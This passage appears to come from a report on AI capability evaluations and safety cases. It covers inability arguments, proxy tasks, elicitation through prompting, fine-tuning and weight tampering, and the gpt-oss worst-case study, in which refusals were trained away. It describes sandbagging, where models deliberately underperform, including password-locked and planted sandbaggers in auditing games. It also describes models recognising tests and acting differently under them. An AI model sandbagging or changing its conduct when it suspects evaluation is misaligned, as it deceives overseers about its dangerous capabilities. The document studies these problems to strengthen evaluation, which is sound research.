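Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* offers a more practical definition, in which a capability evaluation produces a numerical upper bound on how high particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluator first chooses the measure, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator then constructs a proxy task, a safe and measurable stand-in for the dangerous one, and tries to get the model's best performance on it, which is known as elicitation. Finally, the evaluator extrapolates from the proxy task to the original measure.

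This practical definition ties the result to one deployment, unlike Harding and Sharadin's general notion of ability. The same model could have a low upper bound while it runs on its developer's servers and a much higher one once anyone can download it. The definition suits a developer deciding about a release, but it requires an upper bound, which is hard to get from tests.

### One success against any number of failures

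Leaving aside reliability, the logical form of the two claims is:

- **The model can do X:** there is at least one set of conditions in which it succeeds at X.
- **The model cannot do X:** in every set of conditions, it fails at X.

In Torabi Dashti and Basin's sense, the claim that a model can do X is an obligation, because adding behaviours to the model cannot make the claim false. The claim that it cannot do X is a prohibition, since only adding behaviours, not removing them, could make that claim false. A single success therefore proves that the model can do X, but no number of failures proves that it cannot.

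A success may be a fluke, since even a program that prints random characters has a tiny chance of printing a working attack program. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the test or examining how the model reached its answer. No comparable method can prove from a series of failures that a model cannot do the task.

In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart therefore conclude that evaluations establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper ones. They give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, tested on buffer overflows, which are errors where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, the model at first exploited only 5% of these weaknesses. That figure was accurate for that test but greatly underestimated what the model could do. When a later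 project, Naptime, put different software around it, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart call this limit fundamental as long as evaluators measure capabilities from observed behaviour. But a developer can argue for inability by combining a model's failures with other premises, which make up most of such an argument.

### A wider claim than "shall not"

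"The thrust reverser shall not deploy in flight" concerns one design under stated conditions. An inability claim covers much more.

| | Thrust reverser | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | lever positions and sensor readings | any text or file that a user sends |
| Attached equipment | the parts on the drawings | any tools that a user connects |
| The system itself | one certified design | also versions with further training |
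| Users | crews who want it to stay shut | also people who want the forbidden result |
| Techniques | normal operation and foreseeable faults | also methods that people discover later |

A comparable claim about the reverser would be that no mechanic, with any tools, could make it open in flight. Nobody requires a manufacturer to show this. A model, however, may lack a capability when the developer delivers it, and a user could realistically add that capability with a modest amount of training.

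Taken literally, the claim that a model cannot do a task would be false of every model. Someone with enough data and computing power could keep training even a very weak model until it did the task, replacing practically everything it had learned. An inability claim therefore needs a limit on effort, such as a budget or level of skill. Goemans and colleagues set this limit by specifying the type of attacker, for example a person without technical expertise.

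Harding and Sharadin draw the line differently. They would treat a complex system that chains a model together with others as a new model with its own capabilities. That is sensible when researchers compare models, but it would be a poor defence for a developer, because an attacker who uses such a system has the capability whether or not the system counts as a new model.

Security also affects how much the claim has to cover. If the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, stay on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict what outsiders do with them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators then have an advantage over attackers, since they can use versions without safety training and train them further for the dangerous task. Evaluators lose most of this advantage if the weights are stolen or leaked, or if the developer publishes them, so an inability claim that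 was true of the hosted model can become false.

### When failure is the good news

If a kettle fails to heat during a demonstration, the manufacturer will want to know why and will soon find that it was unplugged. A disconnected tool also makes a model fail a capability evaluation, but the developer hoped for that result, so nobody at the company has the same motive to look for the cause. Unclear instructions, short time limits, and scoring programs that reject correct answers in an unexpected format also make the model fail. All of these flaws benefit the developer by making the model look safer.

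Goemans and colleagues list defeaters, or reasons the safety argument might fail. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks at which the model performs badly. They propose having outsiders validate the choice of tasks and letting independent reviewers read the records of individual runs. Reviewers can then see whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because of a fault in the test setup, such as an expired password.

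Other mistakes make the score too high. If the test questions were in the training data, for instance, the model may have memorized the answers. This would be a serious flaw in a test of usefulness, but in an inability argument it is the safer kind of error, because it overstates what the model can do. The developer has a good reason to find and correct such a mistake, and much less reason to look for a broken tool that makes the score too low. Correcting mainly the mistakes that raise the score will lower the result, even if every correction is honest.

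Evaluators can check a test by giving it to people who should be able to pass it. If experienced security researchers also fail under the same conditions, the model's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

### The inability argument in the cyber template

The template by Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the AI Security Institute, has a branching structure of claims. Its main argument can be reduced to six premises.

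1. The developer has identified every way in which the model could create an unacceptable cyber risk.
2. If the model cannot enable the easiest of these attacks, it cannot enable the others.
3. The model could enable the easiest attacks only if it could succeed at the proxy tasks.
4. The model failed the proxy tasks.
5. The evaluators' elicitation was adequate, so the failure reflects what the model can do.
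6. Nothing relevant changes after the evaluation.

Premises 4 and 5 imply that the model cannot do the proxy tasks. Premise 3 then rules out the easiest attacks, premise 2 rules out the harder ones, and premise 1 rules out any that are not on the list. Premise 6 extends the conclusion from the day of the test to the period of use. The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about the premises themselves.

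Premise 5 fails if attackers know better techniques than the evaluators, or if the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Premise 6 fails if somebody finds a better technique after release, so the developer has to keep watching for new techniques and repeat the evaluation.

### Whether the developer has thought of every attack

The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models. The attackers range from complete novices to well-funded states, and their methods include sending deceptive emails, using malicious software and exploiting weaknesses in programs. Novel attacks do not resemble any known attack, and the developer cannot list them in advance. The two categories cover all attacks only because "novel" includes whatever is missing from the list.

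The template has the developer plan for novel attacks instead of listing them. The developer monitors how people use the model and what attacks occur in the world, revises the safety case if something new turns up, and has an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues say this could fail because the harm could occur faster than anyone can notice and respond, and because a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

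Even the list of conventional attacks may be incomplete, because governments keep some methods secret. To address this, the template calls for working with national cybersecurity authorities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a developer may be able to justify claiming that its list of routes to misuse by people is complete, but only if the evaluators can find every route that the attackers could. That condition is hard to meet when the attacker is a state. They consider it even harder to meet for AI systems that act on their own, because these may notice routes that no human has considered.

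Designers of nuclear weapons could rely on physics when they could not foresee every accident, but developers of AI models have no comparable theory of how a model might cause harm. Goemans and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

### From the easiest attacks to harder ones

The second premise is that if a model cannot help a novice with the simplest cyberattack, it cannot help with more sophisticated ones, just as an athlete who cannot clear one metre in the high jump will not clear two. If so, the developer need not test those harder attacks, which saves a great deal of work.

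But the difficulty of attacks may not follow a single scale. Barnett and Thiergart note that models learn from different material than people do and may have very different strengths. A task that is easy for a person can be difficult for a model, and vice versa. Which attack is easiest also depends on who is using the model. An expert can recognise and correct a wrong answer that might leave a novice stuck, so a model that is useless to novices could still help experts.

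One reply is that experts need less help. A capable attacker may find it easier to carry out an attack directly than to get useful work from a mediocre model. Barnett and Thiergart find this plausible for systems that do not significantly exceed human abilities, but add that a weaker system could still be worth the effort if it automated attacks on a large scale. Goemans and colleagues want future templates to cover whether AI makes attacks more frequent as well as more sophisticated.

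The template requires developers to test at least the easiest risk models and to justify their selection. A prudent selection would include a risk model in which a skilled attacker wants to save time. The high-jump argument is reasonable within a series of similar tasks, but weak across different kinds of attack or attacker.

### What failing a proxy task implies

In the template, evaluators use capture-the-flag exercises on finding and exploiting software weaknesses, because they cannot ask a model to break into a real power station. A model might have to identify which file contains a weakness, and then which lines of code are responsible.

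Goemans and colleagues describe proxy tasks as ones where performance correlates with the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart state the stronger condition that the argument needs, which is that success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. Let H mean that the model can enable the harm and P that it can do the proxy task. The developer has evidence for "not P" and wants to conclude "not H". That step is valid only if

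H implies P.

A proxy task used to rule out a capability should be something the capability requires, not just something correlated with it. People who can parallel park are generally better drivers than people who cannot, but somebody who fails a parking test may still be able to drive from Paris to Berlin. Being able to start the engine would be a better proxy, since nobody can drive to Berlin without it.

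Necessary steps are often easy, which becomes a problem as models improve. Once a model can do an easy step, the proxy task no longer supports the inability argument, although passing it does not show that the model is dangerous. Evaluators then have to use harder tasks that resemble the real attack more closely, but it is less clear that an attacker would need the step the model fails. For instance, an attacker who can trick an employee into revealing a password does not need a model that finds errors in code.

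Combining results from tests of separate skills is also risky. A model may narrowly fail at both finding weaknesses and exploiting them, but a user with a little knowledge could supply what it lacks in each. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every part of a task might still pick up the missing skill during use.

"Failing" in the template means scoring below a threshold, and the threshold needs evidence. Evaluators should know how well technical novices and cybersecurity apprentices perform with only an internet search, so that they can tell which scores would mean the model gives real help. Experiments are the best way to measure this, but a volunteer may give up much sooner than a criminal would. Goemans and colleagues suggest supplementing experiments with expert judgement and with tests of how well people can predict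 a model's results under new conditions.

With this evidence, a developer can make a reasonable case for a narrow claim about novices, if the proxy tasks are clearly easier than the attack and there is no obvious way to carry out the attack without doing them. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could justify the premise for AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might succeed by methods that do not require competence at the proxy tasks.

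### Fifty failures and a thousand attempts

Suppose the model fails a proxy task 50 times out of 50. By the 3/n bound, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%. That rate is per attempt, and an attacker may make 1,000. For various true rates, the table shows how often a test of 50 attempts would produce no successes and how often an attacker making 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once. It assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker is no more likely than the evaluators to succeed on each one.

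| True success rate per attempt | All 50 test attempts fail | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | almost certain |
| 1% | 61% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 95% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 10% |

If the true success rate were 0.1%, a test of this size would almost always record no successes, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts would probably succeed at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, evaluators would need about 58,000 attempts with no successes. This is feasible for a short task that a computer can score, but not for one that takes a person several days.

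Many attempts help an attacker only if successes are easy to recognise. A successful break-in to a computer is obvious, so a program can keep trying until one works. But if checking each answer takes weeks of laboratory work, one correct answer among 999 wrong ones is of very little use. Evaluators should therefore consider how easily an attacker could sort good answers from bad ones before deciding what a success rate of 1% means.

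### A trial with laboratory novices

Human uplift experiments usually have far fewer attempts than automated tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a set sequence of tasks.

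In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters, and also with AI raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. They calculated that, at this lower rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to a success rate of about 12% with AI.

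Other results weakly suggest some benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues recorded progress through 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Their Bayesian analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is less persuasive than their preregistered main outcome.

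A developer who cites such a trial in an inability argument should report the upper end of the interval as well as the finding of "no significant difference". In this trial the upper end is an effect of about 2.6 times, and the developer would have to explain why an effect that large would be acceptable. The bound applies only to similar people using similar models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, and more capable models have since replaced those in the trial.

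Models had done very well on written biology tests, but in the trial this did not clearly translate into success for novices at the lab bench. High scores on a proxy task can therefore overstate the danger, but it does not follow that low scores rule it out.

### How doubts about the premises add up

The template treats each claim as simply true once the evidence supports it. Goemans and colleagues regard this as a limitation, and suggest giving each claim a probability and working out what follows for the whole. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of the six premises and treats them as independent. The probability that all six are true is

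0.9⁶ ≈ 53%.

If a reader is 95% confident in each premise and the premises are independent, the probability that all of them hold is about 74%. This figure measures how far a reader can rely on the argument, not how likely the model is to be safe, since the model may be harmless even if the argument is faulty. In practice the premises are not independent, because evaluators who understand attackers poorly will probably make mistakes in both the list of attacks and the proxy tasks.

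Barnett and Thiergart agree with Goemans and colleagues that developers should state their assumptions openly, but they differ on what should happen when an assumption is weak. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require a published list of assumptions, with justifications that outside experts review. If the experts find the justifications inadequate for a high-risk system, development should stop. Goemans and colleagues expect even imperfect safety cases to make decisions more rigorous, and do not claim that their template guarantees safety.

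The AI Security Institute takes a position between these. It considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but expects confidence to fall as test results approach a dangerous level. Developers then need further arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse. These arguments will usually still include some claims about what the model cannot do, for example that it lacks the capability to cause harm intentionally.

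### The criticism from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, criticizes how AI developers have borrowed the safety case. Papers on frontier AI justify using safety cases by citing their record in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. The York researchers argue that this justification works only if developers also adopt the methods behind that record, and that much of the AI literature has taken the name and basic idea but left out essential parts.

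The researchers' main complaint is that most AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a finished model, whereas an engineering safety case covers a system's whole life. The evidence in these AI cases is that tests have found no dangerous capability. The researchers say an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. They would have an AI safety case include evidence from every stage, such as how developers chose the training data and what they did about each hazard they had identified.

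They also criticise the template's claim about novel cyberattacks because no argument connects it to its evidence. This objection is strong. The evidence is that the developer monitors the model and has plans to respond, which may show that the developer would notice a new kind of attack, but not that the model cannot enable one. This part of the template is about safeguards, although the template as a whole sets out to argue from inability.

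Goemans and colleagues had anticipated some of the criticism in 2024. They limited the template to release decisions but acknowledged that earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model at all, also matter. They called it a proof of concept and said that methods from other industries might not transfer well to frontier AI. The AI Security Institute also said that a full safety case would need to cover matters such as the organisation's safety culture and staff training.

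These replies answer the criticism that the rest of the safety case was overlooked, but they do not supply the missing evidence. The York researchers accept that some engineering methods will be hard to transfer, and expect difficulty applying formal methods to large neural networks. A developer can record every decision about training data and still not know what the model has learned from it. Such records are most useful as prior evidence. If a developer has good reason to think that training gave the model little opportunity to acquire a capability, 50 failures are more convincing than they would be for a model nobody knows anything about.

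## Elicitation: testing that tries to make the model succeed

When a model has failed a proxy task fifty times, the developer can strengthen the evidence that it lacks the capability by trying hard to make it succeed. This effort, called elicitation, is the counterpart of robustness testing, except that evaluators look for one convincing success instead of one unwanted deployment. If they find none, the strength of the evidence depends on how well they searched.

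### From a better prompt to further training

Suppose evaluators ask a model to find a weakness in a program and exploit it, and the model fails. The easiest next step is to improve the prompt with clearer instructions, worked examples or a request to reason step by step. Small details in a prompt can affect the result. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

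Evaluators can also give the model tools. With a terminal, the model can run its attack program, read the error message and correct the mistake, instead of guessing whether the program works. Evaluators also build a scaffold around the tools, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and carries out its commands. Changing the software around the model raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5% to 71%.

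Evaluators can also let the model try many times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If they have no way to check the attempts, they can take the model's most common answer, but this will be wrong whenever the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

If the model refuses, evaluators can switch to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on the dangerous task or a similar one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

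Heavy fine-tuning makes it unclear whether evaluators are revealing an ability or adding one. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to translate like a professional, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply the ability.

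Whether evaluators should count skills they have taught the model themselves depends on the claim they are testing. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can also teach the model new skills, so evaluators should count the ones they taught it. If users can only send prompts, a score after heavy training may overstate what those users could get the model to do.

### What people could extract and what use could unlock

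Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what people could get out of a model by prompting it, building software around it or training it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do if inputs in real use bring out an ability that stayed hidden in the evaluation. In each case, the developer uses a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as the person or model it cannot trust.

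In human-bounding elicitation, a group of people called a red team stands in for the attackers. The main premise is that the red team is at least as capable as those attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to misuse the model and be more skilled than most of them. The premise becomes harder to defend as new techniques appear. While the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation with those techniques. But if anyone can download the model, no red team can represent everyone who will ever work on it.

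This comparison with attackers also applies only to misuse. If the concern is that a model could cause harm on its own, evaluators have to get close to the limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart consider it unclear how anyone could currently justify claiming to have reached that limit.

Generalization-bounding elicitation depends on why a model might underperform. If evaluators only prompt a helpful-only version, their argument has three premises:

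1. The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform, such as an aversion to harmful tasks, a habit of imitating people, or sandbagging.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours.
3. Those that remain are unlikely.

The second premise is plausible for an aversion to harmful tasks. The aversion will appear in helpful-only training if that training includes some harmful tasks, and the training can then correct it. But sandbagging might be limited to the few tasks that matter most, and so never appear in training.

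Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging: it cannot work out that sandbagging would be useful, its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and it does worse on harder tasks in the usual way. The first kind is becoming harder to obtain. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier models already have many of the abilities that sandbagging requires, including the ability to adjust their performance to match a weaker system.

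A developer who cannot rule out sandbagging can fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. The premises are then different:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises underperformance.
3. Where the training penalises underperformance, it removes it.

Any of these methods can fail. Suppose a developer trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training may not stop the sandbagging.

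The second premise fails if graders cannot tell a mediocre answer from the best one the model could give. Demonstrations can also teach a way of working that suits people better than models. For example, Redwood Research mentions AI agents that checked their scores about eight times as often as people did on the same research tasks.

The third premise can fail in reinforcement learning if the model never tries the approach that would work, because then there is no success to reward. People can reduce this risk by suggesting approaches and checking that the model follows them.

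### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to find out, before the release, how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. In this human-bounding elicitation, they assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

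The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another for cyberattacks, with a terminal and 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%, so reporting the zero as inability would have been a serious mistake. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Compared with o3, an earlier OpenAI model whose weights are not public, it scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's own biology tests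 and lower on the others. On four outside tests, the two were about equal on average.

The training for cyberattacks made little difference. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%. Other methods, such as imitating successful attempts or choosing the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points.

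Wallace and colleagues also extrapolated from repeated attempts, estimating that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of the challenges at least once. An attacker searching published source code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but on a live network, hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Part of the evidence was that the trained model mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, the same error would affect its assessment of gpt-oss.

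The low cyber scores are also less reassuring than they look. Many failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, rather than a lack of security knowledge. A better scaffold might fix these problems, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was simple. They also had no real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities to train on. Even so, their test was much more demanding than prompting a model trained to refuse, and few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods.

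### Tampering as the counterpart of fault injection

Evaluators can change a model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) draw on the engineering rule that a critical system should withstand at least as much stress in testing as in use. Builders, for example, design for loads several times greater than they expect. Similarly, if a model still fails at a task after evaluators have altered it to make success easier, they can be more confident that no prompt will make it succeed.

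Che and colleagues tested this idea on 65 versions of one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from which developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology. They used five attacks that search for effective prompts and six that tamper with the model. Of those six, two change the model's activations, one deletes some of its weights, one fine-tunes it on ordinary encyclopedia text, and two fine-tune it on biology papers. After the attacks, they measured how many multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology each version answered correctly.

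In one case, the original model answered 70% of questions correctly and the altered version 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the altered version's score to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

The better of the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK's AI Security Institute then contributed its own prompt attack, which most of the researchers had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. Tampering also took less computation than the best prompt attacks. No fine-tuning attack used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps.

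These results support using tampering as a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, but not as a guaranteed upper bound. On the original model, which was not one of the 65, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. The 65 versions also all come from one model, and many are successive stages of the same training runs, so they are not 65 independent tests. Developers who rely on this method should add a safety margin for exceptions like the five versions on which the institute's attack did better.

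The experiment also leaves open whether training on biology papers recovered old knowledge or taught it to the model again. To tell the difference, researchers need a model they know still has the ability.

### Planted abilities

Researchers can test elicitation methods on password-locked models, which perform well if the prompt contains a password and poorly if it doesn't. They measure a model's full ability with the password, then see how much of that ability evaluators can recover without the password. This is similar to fault seeding, in which engineers plant known faults to find out how good their tests are.

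Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning recovers hidden performance in small password-locked models. For tasks with long answers, such as coding or mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

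Training on one group of problems also improved performance on others, and could recover abilities locked with a different password. Supervised fine-tuning recovered less when only poor demonstrations were available. Reinforcement learning still recovered most of the hidden performance, as long as the demonstrations were not too poor and a grader could recognise good answers.

Fine-tuning is less likely to reveal a model's hidden ability when the model is better at the task than the people demonstrating it. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable for very capable models. Wrongly concluding that a model lacks an ability would also do the most damage with these models.

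A simple way to score elicitation is to calculate how much of the hidden performance it recovers:

R = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after fine-tuning, then R is 30/40, or 0.75. A value near 1 means the evaluators recovered nearly all of the performance that the password unlocks. A value well above 1 suggests that fine-tuning taught the model something new or brought out more than the password did.

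### The auditing games

Evaluators of a real model do not know whether it has hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute, therefore ran a contest to detect planted abilities. A red team prepared five models, two that were sandbagging and three benign ones with no hidden ability. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

The red team had given some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make false alarms more likely. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or higher for every sandbagging model and at 50% or lower for every benign one, and to back each accusation with clear evidence.

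In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, vary the prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune them. The table shows the probability the blue team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
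| Cedar | sandbagging on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | sandbagging on computer security only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | benign | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | benign | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | benign | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team got only one model right in the first phase, and even reported that Cedar was the only one fit for deployment. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weaker model. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusual improvements, but some benign models improved more than Cedar.

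Reading the answers also led to false accusations. Yew was a copy of a small benign model, padded to appear larger, and the blue team already had the original for comparison. The team expected better results from a model of Yew's apparent size, so it found the poor ones suspicious. An automated reviewer accused Baobab partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to 50%.

Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on a single correct demonstration of a task, Cedar improved strongly on the tasks where it had been sandbagging, and the blue team identified it as sandbagging. The team did not have time to train Oak on computer security. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in computer security, and changed its verdict on Oak from correct to wrong.

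When the researchers later gave Oak one demonstration of a computer security task, its score rose by 35 percentage points. Its password raised the score by 13, so R was about 2.7. The demonstration clearly removed the sandbagging, but the 35-point gain overstated how much sandbagging had lowered Oak's score.

Training the models not to refuse cut refusals almost to zero but recovered no capability, and scores on most of the tests declined. Similar training revealed a great deal of capability in the gpt-oss study because refusals were the obstacle there. A model that gives wrong answers without refusing needs a different elicitation method.

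Benign models also improved after fine-tuning, in one case by ten percentage points on difficult science questions. The clearest example was noughts and crosses, where most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The training taught the models how to beat that opponent, so their improvement didn't show that they had been hiding any skill.

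Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers fine-tune on the task they are evaluating. This is good advice for testing a claim that a model lacks an ability, because if fine-tuning raises the score, it matters little whether the model was hiding the ability or only lacked practice. Detection still matters, because a developer who finds a model sandbagging has learned something important about its behaviour in general.

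### Adding noise and switching parts off

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried a method much like fault injection. They added random noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak and measured whether the scores rose. Noise normally lowers a model's scores, but if part of the model is holding its performance back, noise could disrupt that part and raise them.

On average, the best score with noise was 9% higher than the score without noise on tasks where the models were sandbagging, and 4% higher on tasks where they were not. The difference was in the expected direction but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. In earlier experiments with models that researchers had merely told to underperform, noise had typically doubled the scores.

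A more selective approach is to switch off particular parts of the model. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* with attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of a text. They gave four models the same questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They then compared which heads were active together in each case, and switched off those that had lost the most connections to their usual group when the model had an incentive to answer wrongly.

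Switching off these heads recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. The result held for all four models and for each of four ways of grouping the heads. When the models were answering honestly, switching off the heads lowered performance by at most 1.25 percentage points.

This method would be harder to use on a model that sandbags without instructions. Niyigaba and colleagues chose the heads by comparing honest answers with deliberately wrong ones, but evaluators of such a model would not know which answers were honest. They could tell the model to underperform and hope that the same heads are responsible when it does so unprompted. The weak results with noise on Cedar and Oak are a reason for caution, because methods that work on instructed models may work much less well on others.

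### A system that may recognise the test

If a reverser controller behaves differently in flight than on a test rig, the rig has left out something physical, such as vibration or cold. A model, unlike the controller, can pick up clues that it is being evaluated, from the wording of a task or from files that look artificial. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which models showed some awareness of being evaluated and behaved differently as a result. Niyigaba and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which a model deliberately underperformed without being told to.

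The nearest engineering precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which Greenblatt and colleagues mention. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them. Volkswagen's engineers added this function on purpose, whereas similar behaviour might emerge in a model from training without anyone intending it. Investigators could also compare the cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road, but evaluators cannot simply compare a model's behaviour in tests and in real use when the task is a serious crime.

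Recognition undermines the arithmetic of repeated tests. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model can do a dangerous task. If it can, they think there is a 10% chance that it recognises the test and always underperforms. Otherwise a capable model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 attempts. After 50 failures, the probability that the model is capable is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 2.4%.

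Another 5,000 failures would leave the figure at 2.4%, because they would all have the same explanation. This is the same problem as common-cause failure, but with tests instead of inhibits. To lower the figure, evaluators have to make recognition less likely or use a method that works despite it.

Fine-tuning is such a method if it changes the model's behaviour in the test itself. It could still fail if a model performs well whenever it recognises training and underperforms elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. Their models had a fixed habit of underperforming and did not need to reason about when to use it. A model that reasons about when to underperform might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could be visible. It might also be harder to correct if it adapted to the evaluators' methods.

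### How far the analogy with fault injection goes

Fault injection and elicitation both aim to produce in days what might otherwise take years to appear. Arlat and colleagues suggested that an injected fault can be a good substitute for a real one if it causes the same errors, even if its origin is different. Redwood Research similarly argues about sandbagging that if training only has to remove a simple habit of underperforming, it should not matter much how the habit arose. Experiments with several kinds of planted sandbagging could support this, although they are limited by the fact that somebody designed every planted example.

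The analogy is weaker for choosing what to inject. Engineers have fault models based on how hardware breaks, but evaluators have no agreed list of the ways a model's ability could stay hidden or an attacker could bring it out, and researchers keep finding more of both.

Che and colleagues took a small step towards such a list. They found that three underlying factors account for 89% of the variation in how well their eleven attacks worked on different versions of the model. If other models show a similar pattern, a few well-chosen attacks could represent many, but so far the finding covers only one small model and one subject.

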